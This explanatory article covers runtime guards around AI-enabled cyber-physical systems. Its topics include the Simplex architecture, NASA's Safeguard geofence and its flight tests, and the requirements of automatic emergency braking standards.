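# Geofences, emergency braking and layered guards: how cyber-physical systems that use AI perception can be made moderately safe

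## What is a guard, and why put one around a system that uses AI?

A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and control physical things, such as a car, a drone or a reactor. Engineers have long fitted such systems with guards, which are components that check the system's behaviour while it runs and intervene when it is about to break a safety condition. The equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave safe limits is a guard, and so is the automatic emergency braking in a car. Machine learning has made guards more important. It lets cars and drones do things nobody knew how to program by hand, but it also removes the usual means of showing that they do them safely.

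The technical term for "showing" here is assurance, which means justified confidence that a stated failure will occur no more often than a stated bound. A system that has worked well for years still lacks assurance if nobody can give good reasons to expect that record to continue. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) argues that engineers should trust the AI parts of a system as little as possible and get assurance from simpler parts around them. Other researchers want to assure the AI itself. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls these two approaches "safe use of AI" and "safe AI", and favours the first.

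### Perception, action and the models between them

Anything that interacts effectively with part of the world needs a model of that part. For a simple control system, the model is a set of equations that the designers use to derive the control laws. A self-driving car has to build much of its model as it drives.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide that model into a local model and a domain model. The local model is the car's current picture of its surroundings: the road layout, obstructions, signs and signals, the positions of other road users and what they seem about to do. The domain model describes how such things behave, including the physics of braking and tyre friction as well as human reaction times. The car can use both to predict how the scene will develop over the next few seconds.

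A perception subsystem turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into the local model. An action subsystem then uses the local and domain models to choose a manoeuvre, such as moving into the gap between two cars, and operates the steering, brakes and accelerator to carry it out. If there is a cyclist ahead, perception supplies the cyclist's position and speed, the domain model gives a range of places where the cyclist could be two seconds later, and the action subsystem slows down or pulls out to pass.

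Either subsystem may use machine learning, but the action subsystem is much easier to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that a guard can in effect simulate a proposed action against the local model of the surroundings and check whether it ends badly. A guard that does this is called an action guard. It can be built with conventional software, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

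Perception is harder to check, because there is usually nothing reliable to compare it with. If a car had a second, reliable source for where the pedestrians are, it would already be using that source to drive. Later checks also miss errors in perception. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give the example of a pedestrian missing from the car's representation of the scene. All the reasoning after that point can be formally correct but based on a scene without the pedestrian.

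### Why learned perception resists assurance

For conventional critical software, engineers identify the hazards, derive requirements that remove or reduce them, and write a specification that meets those requirements. They then show that the finished program meets the specification and contains nothing else that could do harm. Every step requires someone to understand how the software works.

A neural network contains very little that can be understood in this sense. Its behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No engineer wrote down a method for recognising a pedestrian, so there is none to inspect. There is usually no formal specification of "pedestrian" to check the network against either. The developers hope that a network that gives correct outputs for the training examples will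 also do so for similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this.

This hope is known to fail in some cases. Researchers can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still change the classifier's answer, sometimes to something wildly different. Small stickers on a real traffic sign can have the same effect. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for guaranteeing stability against such changes have so far scaled only to fairly simple networks. They add that stability is not quite the goal, since a guard needs an accurate picture of the road and a stable network can still be wrong. More recently, in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, judged that complete verification of realistic learned pipelines remains out of reach. Their paper is a research agenda that grew out of a specialist seminar, so this is informed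 opinion rather than a proof of impossibility.

Testing a car can support modest claims about its safety, but showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take about 115,000 years of failure-free running. Airliners reach such rates because their makers combine a feasible amount of testing with prior confidence in a design that people have examined, but a trained network cannot provide that prior confidence.

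This leaves runtime verification, the general name for what guards do. The engineer adds a component that checks a property in the circumstances the system actually meets, instead of showing in advance that the property holds in every possible circumstance. The checker is then the part that engineers must understand thoroughly, and it can be small. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the check and the response to it both add complexity and can introduce hazards. The most familiar is the spurious intervention, in which the guard acts when there is no danger.

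### The Simplex idea

The best-known pattern for building such a system predates the current wave of AI and was developed for factories. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The standard protection, several computers running the same program and voting on the output, didn't help because every copy contains the same design errors. Worse, an upgrade to a minority of the computers has no effect because the others outvote them, while a buggy upgrade to the majority brings the plant down.

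Their answer, which they called the Simplex architecture, allows the controllers to produce different outputs and judges them by the state of the plant. New software may issue any command as long as the plant stays within its safe operating states. If the plant would not fail safely by itself, a trusted safety unit sits between the new software and the rest of the system and can take over. They demonstrated this with a personal computer controlling an inverted pendulum (a rod that falls over unless something keeps correcting it), and invited audience members to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it.

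Lui Sha later gave a simpler illustration in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). The task is to sort a list using two programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, delete or alter them, then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

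Commands to a machine are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a given command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the system therefore rejects any command that might take the machine outside its stability margin and otherwise accepts what the complex controller commands. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have more than 25 years of service behind them. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

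Current descriptions keep the same parts. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists a high-performance controller that need not guarantee anything, a high-assurance controller that may perform worse, and a decision module that switches between them. The module switches to the high-assurance controller when the other proposes something unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. Zheng and colleagues add a milder intervention, in which the guard blocks or alters a single action and leaves the high-performance controller in charge. In their examples, the safe controller may do no more than brake, hover or hold the vehicle to a low speed. Engineers have since put the pattern around learned components too, including in the two cases that *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) works through.

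Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time. Sha and colleagues also assume that the controllers can observe the state of the plant, an assumption that mattered little in 1995 but matters a great deal for cars. A sensor can measure a pendulum's angle, but no sensor directly measures whether a child is about to step out from behind a van, so the car has to rely on perception for that. The original Simplex idea therefore addresses the choice of action and largely presupposes perception. Attempts to extend it include *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the pattern to the perception layer.

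### Demands and layers

A demand is an occasion when the guard must act because the layers before it have not kept the system safe. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the guard then fails. Suppose the primary system, the full-function system that does the job when nothing goes wrong, places a demand on its guard once in 1,000 hours, and the guard fails on one demand in 1,000. Danger then gets past both about once in a million hours. An engineer can lower that rate by improving the guard or by making demands rarer.

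Defence in depth is the use of successive layers of protection, each meant to catch what the layer before it missed. One benefit is that the later layers are needed less often. The term is common in nuclear engineering. Under the US nuclear regulator's definition, reprinted in Nuclear Engineering International, safety must not depend wholly on any single element of a plant's design, construction, maintenance or operation. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a nuclear power station in which a control system runs the reactor efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe envelope while it continues to produce power, and a shutdown system stops it. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly makes shutdowns less frequent, which is useful because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive.

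Layers help less if they all fail for the same reason. Diversity means doing the same job with differently built components, so that they are less likely to fail together. The European Nuclear Society's glossary entry *Diversity* distinguishes this from plain redundancy, which adds more devices that work on the same principle.

BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines an operational design domain, or ODD, as the set of "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" is meant to function, such as certain roads, weather and hours of the day. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* requires a vehicle's developers to show that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. A narrower domain contains fewer hazards and is easier to guard.

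### Assuredly and unassuredly guarded systems

Bloomfield and Rushby classify guarded systems by what the guard depends on. In an assuredly guarded system, assured guards can check and enforce the safety properties without using AI to perceive or act. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that counts as safe while it stays inside a set block of airspace. AI may fly the aircraft, but conventional navigation equipment can locate it and conventional guidance can turn it back.

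In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on AI, usually for perception. A self-driving car with an action guard is the usual example. Even if engineers have verified every line of the guard's code, the guard inherits any mistake in the local model.

Designers can partly choose which class a system falls into. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception if it shares the street with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on its own isolated track. Most commercial interest, though, is in vehicles that share the street.

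Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale, which they call speculative, in which strong assurance supports failure rates of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), modest assurance about 10⁻⁶ and weak assurance about 10⁻³. These rates are sometimes per hour and sometimes per demand. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, already better than the modest level. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than that, which would make them about as safe as airliners.

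In their conclusion, Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "moderately assured architectures" for designs built from diversity and defence in depth, but they don't define it. Elsewhere they call the AI layers of such designs "weakly assured" and say that the structure as a whole can justify "modest confidence", so their vocabulary is a little loose. Here "moderately assured" means supported by modest confidence, well short of the one failure in a billion hours required for airliners. On the figures above, that would not be enough for a car if nothing else stood behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby use the moderately assured layers mainly to reduce demands on a backup guard, the last guard in the chain, which has its own sensing and conventional assurance.

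A conventional backup guard is limited by how little it perceives. If an empty cardboard box is in the road, the primary system may classify it correctly and prepare to drive over it, while the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard, perhaps with another car close behind. A guard with learned perception could recognise the box, or treat it as doubtful early enough to change lanes smoothly. But confidence in that guard would then depend on learned perception, whose errors the guard was meant to protect against.

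## What can a geofence guarantee without AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of an assuredly guarded system is an unmanned aircraft confined to a block of airspace by a geofence. A geofence is a virtual boundary, stored as map coordinates and heights, that a vehicle must not cross. To enforce it, a guard needs only some geometry and the vehicle's own position and motion, which navigation instruments measure directly. That makes it the clearest case of a guard that engineers can build and verify by traditional means. The guard also works the same way whether a person or software is flying. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a jet controlled by a neural network, with a geofence as one of several monitors around it.

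A geofence mainly guards against the fly-away, in which a drone leaves its permitted area and nobody can call it back. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered the protected airspace around Washington, D.C. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst et al., 2018) calls this incident a well-known example of the hazard. A drone can also stray because it loses its position data, its autopilot fails, or its pilot doesn't know the rules or ignores them.

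Most commercial drones with a geofence run it on the same processor as the autopilot and with the same sensors, so if the autopilot fails, the fence may fail too. NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard to remove that dependence. Safeguard applies the Simplex idea of bounding a complex system with a simple one.

### How Safeguard works

Safeguard is a separate box that engineers can attach to almost any drone. *SAFEGUARD* (Dill, Young and Hayhurst, 2016) describes the original design, which has its own power supply, processor and positioning unit and takes no input from the drone's other systems during flight. Its outputs pass through optical isolators, which carry a signal as light so that nothing electrical can travel back into the box.

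Before the flight, the operator loads the fence as a set of polygons, each with a floor and a ceiling. One polygon is the stay-in region, which may contain many stay-out regions, for example around buildings. The operator also loads numbers that describe how the drone moves through the air.

Safeguard has two output lines. The warning line usually goes to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone away. The terminate line goes to a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for instance by cutting power to the motors. Both lines start in the "violation" state and change to "compliant" only once Safeguard has enough evidence that the drone is where it should be, so the drone can't take off with an uninitialised guard.

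In flight, Safeguard repeatedly compares the drone's position with three boundaries around each region:

- The hard boundary is the polygon itself, which the drone must never cross.
- The terminate boundary lies a distance ε inside the hard boundary of a stay-in region, or outside that of a stay-out region. The buffer ε is the furthest the drone could travel after the system cuts its power.
- The warning boundary lies at a distance ρε from the hard boundary. The scale factor ρ is a number greater than 1 that the operator chooses.

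If the drone reaches the terminate boundary, Safeguard treats it as out of control, since a working autopilot would have responded to the warning. It then ends the flight while the drone still has room to fall without crossing the hard boundary. The operator or regulator chooses the method of termination before take-off, and Safeguard does not try to work out the best manoeuvre.

The buffers change during the flight because a faster or higher drone travels further as it falls. A simplified calculation shows by how much. Suppose the drone flies level at speed v and height h, the guard takes a time τ to act, and the position measurement may be wrong by a distance e. Without wind or air resistance, and over flat ground, the buffer is

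ε = v × (τ + √(2h/g)) + e

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 60 m the fall takes about 3.5 seconds. A drone flying at 15 m/s covers 52.5 m in that time and another 7.5 m during a delay of half a second. With a position error of 3 m, the terminate buffer comes to about 63 m. If ρ is 1.5, the warning buffer is about 95 m, which leaves the autopilot roughly two seconds at full speed before termination. Slowing down helps at once, because both buffers shrink.

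These distances take up a lot of land. Safeguard applies its buffers whichever way the drone is heading, so in a field 200 m wide, a drone at that speed and height could avoid warnings only in a strip about 10 m wide down the middle. At 5 m/s and a height of 30 m, the same formula gives a terminate buffer of 18 m.

Safeguard's own calculation gives the predicted fall some extra starting speed, in case the drone is accelerating when the power goes. It then adds the navigation error, a landing buffer that the operator sets, and a small allowance for smoothing the edges of the polygon (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020, *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*).

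### Proofs, flights and two falls

Careless code can give the wrong answer when it checks whether a point lies inside an awkwardly shaped polygon. Safeguard uses two methods for this check. Ray casting draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many edges it crosses; an odd number means the drone is inside. The winding-number method counts how many times the boundary goes round the drone.

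The developers specified the main functions formally and used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to prove many of the core parts correct, including the one that decides whether the ray crosses a given edge. These proofs assume real numbers of unlimited precision, but a computer rounds its numbers, so the running code can disagree with the proven version. Dill and Hayhurst's team therefore compared the two on 500 polygons with 200 test points each, and checked that any point on which they disagreed lay very close to an edge. An earlier simulation had classified a million random points against one stay-in and three stay-out regions without an error. Dill and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a complete proof of the software, but it is far more than anyone can offer for a learned perception system.

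In 2016 Dill, Young and Hayhurst reported successful flights of a first Safeguard prototype on several rotorcraft, including some that ended in termination. In a 2017 follow-up, also titled *SAFEGUARD*, Young, Dill and colleagues tested whether the signals came at the right places. They first flew a drone back and forth across the edge of a rectangular region with Safeguard disconnected from the controls, and found no false alarms or missed detections. They then connected it and sent the drone along a street at 8 m/s towards a stay-out region over a junction. The drone kept retrying its flight plan, and the warning made it stop and back away three times. In another flight, the autopilot ignored the warning to imitate a fly-away, and the terminate signal forced a landing before the drone reached the junction.

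Those flights ended in a controlled landing to spare the drones. NASA reported a campaign in 2020 that instead cut the power and recorded the falls. It comprised 48 flights with four hours in the air, in preparation for a competition in which drones would search an area 50 m square. To end a flight, Geuther and colleagues built a simple unit that cuts the motors' power supply with an explosive wire cutter. In six flights the terminate signal only lit a lamp, and in two it cut a dummy wire, before they armed the system on two drones.

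In the first of these tests, the drone was supposed to complete a search pattern and then head for the boundary. Instead it surged upwards when the operator switched to automatic flight, went into an emergency descent and drifted west on the wind. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the power. The drone fell from about 39 m, travelling roughly 18 m sideways, and came down inside the fence. Safeguard had therefore responded to a real malfunction in the primary system rather than to the planned approach to the boundary.

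The second drone also stayed inside the fence. It followed its plan, flew toward the boundary at 4.9 m/s and fell from a height of 28.5 m into a net the team had laid out, travelling about 15 m horizontally on the way down.

Both drones travelled further than they would have in a fall without air resistance, by about 6 m in the first case and 3 m in the second. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. The first drone also travelled further than the fall distance predicted with the settings loaded for that flight, so part of Safeguard's margin was too small in one of the campaign's two real terminations. The team then proposed a landing buffer of 10 m for winds of up to 15 knots, at the competition's speed limit of 5 m/s and height limit of 30 m. Their largest simulated drift was 22.5 m, including 12.4 m from the fall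 itself, so the new buffer would cover almost all of the remaining 10.1 m. They recommended more flights with the new settings.

From the two falls, Geuther and colleagues estimate that each knot of wind adds 0.57 m of drift to a fall from 30 m. They scale drift in proportion to height, so in the worked example a 15-knot wind would add about 17 m of drift to a fall from 60 m, increasing the terminate buffer from 63 m to about 80 m. Two falls are weak evidence for such a rule, but they are enough to show that leaving out the wind is unsafe.

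The flights also provide little evidence of how rarely Safeguard fails. It responded correctly to all ten terminations in the 2020 campaign, counting the lamps and dummy wires, but a guard that failed on one demand in ten would also get all ten right about a third of the time. Confidence in Safeguard therefore has to come mostly from its simplicity, the proofs and a disciplined development process. NASA wrote the software to its Class B standard, which applies to mission-critical uncrewed space flight. However, the prototypes used off-the-shelf hardware, and Dill, Young and Hayhurst noted in 2016 that several of those parts had no reliability estimates.

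### Where an assured fence can still fail

A position measurement is much easier to assure than a picture of a street, but it can be wrong. Buildings block or reflect satellite signals, trees weaken them, and an attacker can jam them or replace them with false ones (spoofing). Antenna placement also affects accuracy. In the 2020 flights, moving Safeguard's antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone sharply reduced the position errors.

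Safeguard uses a second source of position data. In some tests this was Locata, a system of small ground transmitters that works independently of satellites, but only within range of the transmitters. The version that flew in 2020 compared two sources of GPS data and ended the flight if either failed or if the two diverged too far. This comparison catches a faulty receiver, but it would miss a spoofer who shifts both positions by the same amount. Someone jamming GPS could also trigger the rule and bring the drone down, and whether that is acceptable depends on what is below it.

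Even a guard that works perfectly will enforce the wrong boundary if someone enters the wrong coordinates. The NASA team therefore handles its boundary polygons under the standards for airliners' navigation databases, which require evidence that the data are accurate, up to date, complete and unaltered since they were created.

A geofence can also lose its independence at the last step, when it acts on a predicted breach. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a later programme in which Safeguard was one of several monitors on an eight-rotor drone. The team made 61 flights in which the monitors only logged their decisions and 54 in which the decisions took effect. If the drone's predicted fall crossed the fence, the system told the autopilot to land. This is gentler than cutting the power,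 but it works only if the autopilot still responds to commands. Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot doesn't respond.

Terminating a flight can itself do harm. The drones in the 2020 tests reached about 16 or 17 m/s (roughly 60 km/h) as they fell. Safeguard's designers assume that losing an unmanned aircraft, unlike losing one with passengers aboard, is not in itself a safety catastrophe. That is reasonable over an empty field but not over a crowd. Ancel and colleagues' system estimated where the drone would come down if it lost control, how many people were there, whether they had shelter and how hard the drone would hit them. When the estimated risk was high enough, the system sent the drone to an assigned landing point or landed it at once. The crowds and buildings were virtual, so these flights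 tested the system's logic but not the accuracy of its casualty estimates.

Cutting the power doesn't suit every aircraft, either. A sailplane or flying wing would glide on, perhaps over the fence, so Dill, Young and Hayhurst propose forcing its control surfaces into positions that bring it down quickly. A parachute softens the landing but gives the wind more time to carry the aircraft, so the buffer must be larger.

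A guard on a crewed jet has to steer. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports F-16 tests in which the pilot deliberately flew at a geofence. The guard, called Guardrails, turned the jet until it was flying parallel to the fence. For about 30 seconds it stopped the pilot from banking towards the fence, then returned control once the pilot chose to fly away. When the pilot turned hard towards the fence again, this time with the nose down, the guard kept the jet inside the fence and at a safe height. Such a guard can enforce a geofence without ending the flight, but it must be able to fly the aircraft, so there is much more to verify than with a wire cutter.

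### Consumer geofences and the rules

The geofence in a consumer drone is meant mainly to stop a pilot from entering a forbidden zone by mistake, and it usually depends on the drone's ordinary software and satellite receiver. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) lists several reasons a drone may still end up in restricted airspace, including imprecise fence definitions, sensor failures, bad weather and faulty actuators.

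DJI, a leading drone maker, introduced geofencing around airports in 2013 and later extended it to other sites. On 13 January 2025 it stopped blocking flights into restricted zones in the United States. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025), the app now shows a warning and leaves the decision to the pilot. DJI argued that the change matches the regulators' principle that the operator bears final responsibility. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight and helps authorities enforce the rules. The blocking had been voluntary, since US rules had required only a warning.

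Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that substantial evidence showed automatic geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. A week earlier, a small DJI drone had damaged the wing of an aircraft fighting fires in Los Angeles, but that collision came before the change, so it isn't evidence of the change's effects. A manufacturer can withdraw a voluntary safeguard with a software update, as DJI did, and that would be a serious weakness in a guard that a safety case relied on.

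Since January 2026, DJI drones in Europe with an official class marking have used only the zones that national authorities publish, according to *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* on the Polish technology site benchmark.pl. DJI's own zones had not matched the official ones exactly, so some pilots outside any official restriction could not take off. The European function is called "geo-awareness" and is meant to make operators more aware of the rules and hazards.

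For riskier operations, the guidelines for the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from the international drone-rules group JARUS, and the framework of the European Union's aviation safety agency both recognise geofencing as a way to limit risk. Dill and Hayhurst's team argue that if an operator can show that Safeguard will keep the drone over land where a crash would hurt nobody, the authorities can relax some of the requirements for the rest of the aircraft. The operator could then use cheap components and unproven software inside the fence.

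This trade makes safety depend mostly on the geofence. Two NASA studies that Dill and colleagues draw on, one of farm work and one of rural cargo delivery, classed a failure of the geofencing function as catastrophic because the drone could then reach people or other aircraft. Aviation applies its most demanding standards to functions whose failure is classed this way. Safeguard's developers therefore assumed the strictest level for their map data, but allowed that a less dangerous site might justify a lower one.

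### Cages, corridors and tracks

The same approach works for robots on the ground. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has a sensor in every joint, and a computer can work out where each part of the arm is from the joint angles. A guard can then keep the whole arm inside a fixed volume, called a virtual cage. This is easier than fencing a drone, because the guard needs no satellites and the arm can simply stop. The stopping distance takes the place of ε. If the tip moves at 2 m/s, the guard reacts in 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the tip at 10 m/s², the arm needs 0.4 m to stop. The calculation must also allow for whatever the arm is holding, since a long object can stick out of the cage while the arm stays inside.

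A wheeled robot is harder to keep inside a geofence because its wheels slip, so a position estimated by counting wheel turns becomes less accurate over time. The robot needs a second position reference, such as floor markers or fixed radio beacons.

Where a fence alone would not make an operation safe, the operator can sometimes change the operation. The two NASA studies confined the farm drone to uninhabited fields and the cargo drone to uninhabited corridors. The competition organisers limited speed and height, which shrank the buffers enough to fit a useful search area inside the fence. Bloomfield and Rushby's shuttle bus runs on its own isolated track, so its guard monitors only one dimension, comparing the distance to the end of the permitted section with the bus's braking distance.

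Such changes have drawbacks. A cargo drone that must avoid houses flies a longer route and can't deliver to most doors. A separate track requires money and land, and it has to stay isolated. If people can climb onto it, the bus is no longer safe, even though the guard's calculation remains correct.

A geofence offers no protection against collisions inside the boundary, though stay-out polygons can keep a drone away from mapped buildings. In *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, Moore, Balachandran and colleagues describe 123 flights they made in 2017 and 2018. On some of them, a separate system steered the drone around another drone that was broadcasting its position by radio. A person walking in the field or a crane that arrived that morning is not on the map and does not broadcast a position, so the drone can hit either without approaching the fence.

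## What can automatic emergency braking guarantee?

A guard can prevent collisions with things that are not on its map only if it detects them. The most widespread guard that does this is automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes AEB as a system that detects an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver's braking is too weak.

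Bloomfield and Rushby consider a similar system as a guard for self-driving cars. The guard would check the car's actions against a simple, cautious picture of the road built by conventional software, so it would not inherit mistakes from the primary system's learned perception. Whether this works depends partly on the physics of stopping and partly on what the sensors can tell apart.

### From sensor to brake

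An AEB system usually has a radar at the front of the car, a camera behind the windscreen, or both. From these it estimates the range to the object ahead and the closing speed, or how fast that range is shrinking. Range divided by closing speed gives the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if neither the car nor the object changes speed. With a stopped car 40 m ahead and a closing speed of 20 m/s, the time to collision is two seconds. The system warns the driver when the time to collision falls below one threshold and brakes, if necessary as hard as the tyres allow, when it falls below a second, lower threshold.

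The second threshold must leave enough road to stop in. If a car travels at speed v, its brakes take a time τ to act and it then slows at a rate a, it needs a distance

d = vτ + v²/(2a)

At 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car covers almost 7 m before the brakes act. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², takes another 31 m, for a total of about 38 m. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the total is about 68 m.

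Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives τ + v/(2a), the latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent contact with a stationary object. With hard braking, this is 1.0 second at 40 km/h, 1.7 seconds at 80 km/h and 2.0 seconds at 100 km/h, so AEB has to act earlier at higher speeds.

Acting early causes unnecessary braking, because drivers often approach an obstacle fast and then steer round it. Moving 2 m sideways with a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. On these figures, above about 35 km/h a driver can still steer clear after it is too late to stop. At those speeds, a system that waits until the driver can no longer steer clear will seldom brake unnecessarily, but it will leave too little room to stop. If a car travelling at 80 km/h starts to brake one second before it would reach the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 56 km/h,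 with half its original kinetic energy. Starting half a second earlier reduces the impact speed to about 29 km/h.

### Stopped cars and pedestrians

Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, which makes moving traffic easy to pick out. A stopped car is harder to pick out because it has the same closing speed as every bridge, road sign, guardrail and drain cover ahead. Conventional car radar also measures angles coarsely, especially vertical ones, so an echo from 100 m ahead might come from a car in the lane or a sign above the lane.

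A system that braked for every such echo would be unusable. Designers have therefore often made systems ignore echoes from stationary objects unless the radar had already tracked the object moving or a camera confirmed that it was a vehicle. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also make the system miss a real stopped car. Newer radars with finer angular resolution reduce the problem.

Pedestrians are even harder for AEB to handle than cars, because they return a weaker echo and the system has to distinguish someone standing at the kerb from someone about to step off it. Pedestrian AEB therefore usually relies on a camera and a trained neural network that recognises people in its images. One research system, SMIRK, has a published safety case for its learned pedestrian detector.

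So "AEB" covers some guards that need AI and some that don't. Bloomfield and Rushby note that some driver-assistance systems already use learned perception. Such a system may be a good safety feature, but it falls into their unassuredly guarded class. If its network was trained on data similar to the primary system's, both systems may also miss the same pedestrian.

### What the US standard requires

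The US standard for AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127). It regulates performance and leaves the choice of sensors and software to the manufacturer. The text in force in August 2026, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires AEB to operate between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. The track tests cover a narrower range of speeds, and the car must not touch the target in any test.

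| Target | Test car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, driver does not brake | 10–80 | Day |
| Stopped car, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver does not brake | 40–80 | Day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h, driver brakes moderately | 70–100 | Day |
| Car 12–40 m ahead at the same speed, which then brakes | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult walking across from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark |
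| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 | Day |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking along the car's path, facing away | 10–65 | Day and dark |

"Brakes moderately" means the tester presses the brake pedal about one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (about 4 m/s²). AEB has to supply the rest of the braking the car needs. Testers run the dark tests in no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, with low beams and again with high beams.

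In the test with the child, the system has only about 0.4 seconds to detect the child and work out that the child and the car will cross paths if the parked cars are at their minimum distance. They stand at least 2.2 m to the side of the path of the test car's centre, and a child walking at 5 km/h covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h has to start braking about 1.2 seconds before impact.

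Two further tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which is harmless but gives a strong radar echo. In the other, it drives between two cars parked 4.5 m apart. AEB must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking, so a mild false reaction is allowed.

FMVSS 127 also says manufacturers may not fit a control that lets the driver turn AEB off or reduce it below the required performance, with a few exceptions, such as for police vehicles and towing. The system must detect its own malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and show a warning light.

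The test conditions are much easier than those on ordinary roads. The surface is dry, almost level and free of debris, there is no rain or fog, the sensors are clean and the car drives in a straight line. Test cars never pass under bridges, gantries or overhead signs, which often cause misleading radar echoes. The standard defines the lead vehicle as one in the same lane, facing the same way, so no test includes a car crossing at a junction or coming head-on.

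UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, requires less at high speed. A passenger car approaching a stationary car must avoid it at speeds up to 40 km/h, but a car approaching at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. The regulation also lets manufacturers fit an off switch, as long as AEB turns back on the next time the driver starts the car. In the calculation above, 40 km/h is close to the speed above which a driver can still steer clear after it is too late to brake. The UN rule therefore mostly avoids requiring AEB to brake while a driver could still steer clear, whereas the US rule requires it. Later versions of the UN rule also cover cyclists, for whom FMVSS 127 has no test.

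### Petitions, a lawsuit and a moving deadline

Congress ordered a minimum standard for AEB in 2021. NHTSA issued it as FMVSS 127 in May 2024, with compliance due from 1 September 2029, and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Most new cars already had some form of AEB when the rule was issued, so the dispute is over how well it must work. Twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to fit it voluntarily, and by the end of 2023 they were fitting it to at least 95% of their vehicles, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French.

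Carmakers petitioned NHTSA to relax the rule by permitting contact at up to 10 km/h and by letting a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) refused both requests and made only smaller corrections.

The carmakers reasonably pointed out that the timing of automatic braking varies. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, cited NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles at 16 to 40 km/h, in which the time to collision at which the brakes came on varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h, a car that starts braking 0.15 seconds too late hits the target at about 19 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. To pass every run, a manufacturer therefore has to set the brakes to come on earlier than the average run needs, and accept more false braking.

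But a guard that may fail two runs in seven on a dry track, with a target directly ahead, is a weak guard. NHTSA replied that manufacturers control the variation between their own cars. It also pointed out that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to develop new technology.

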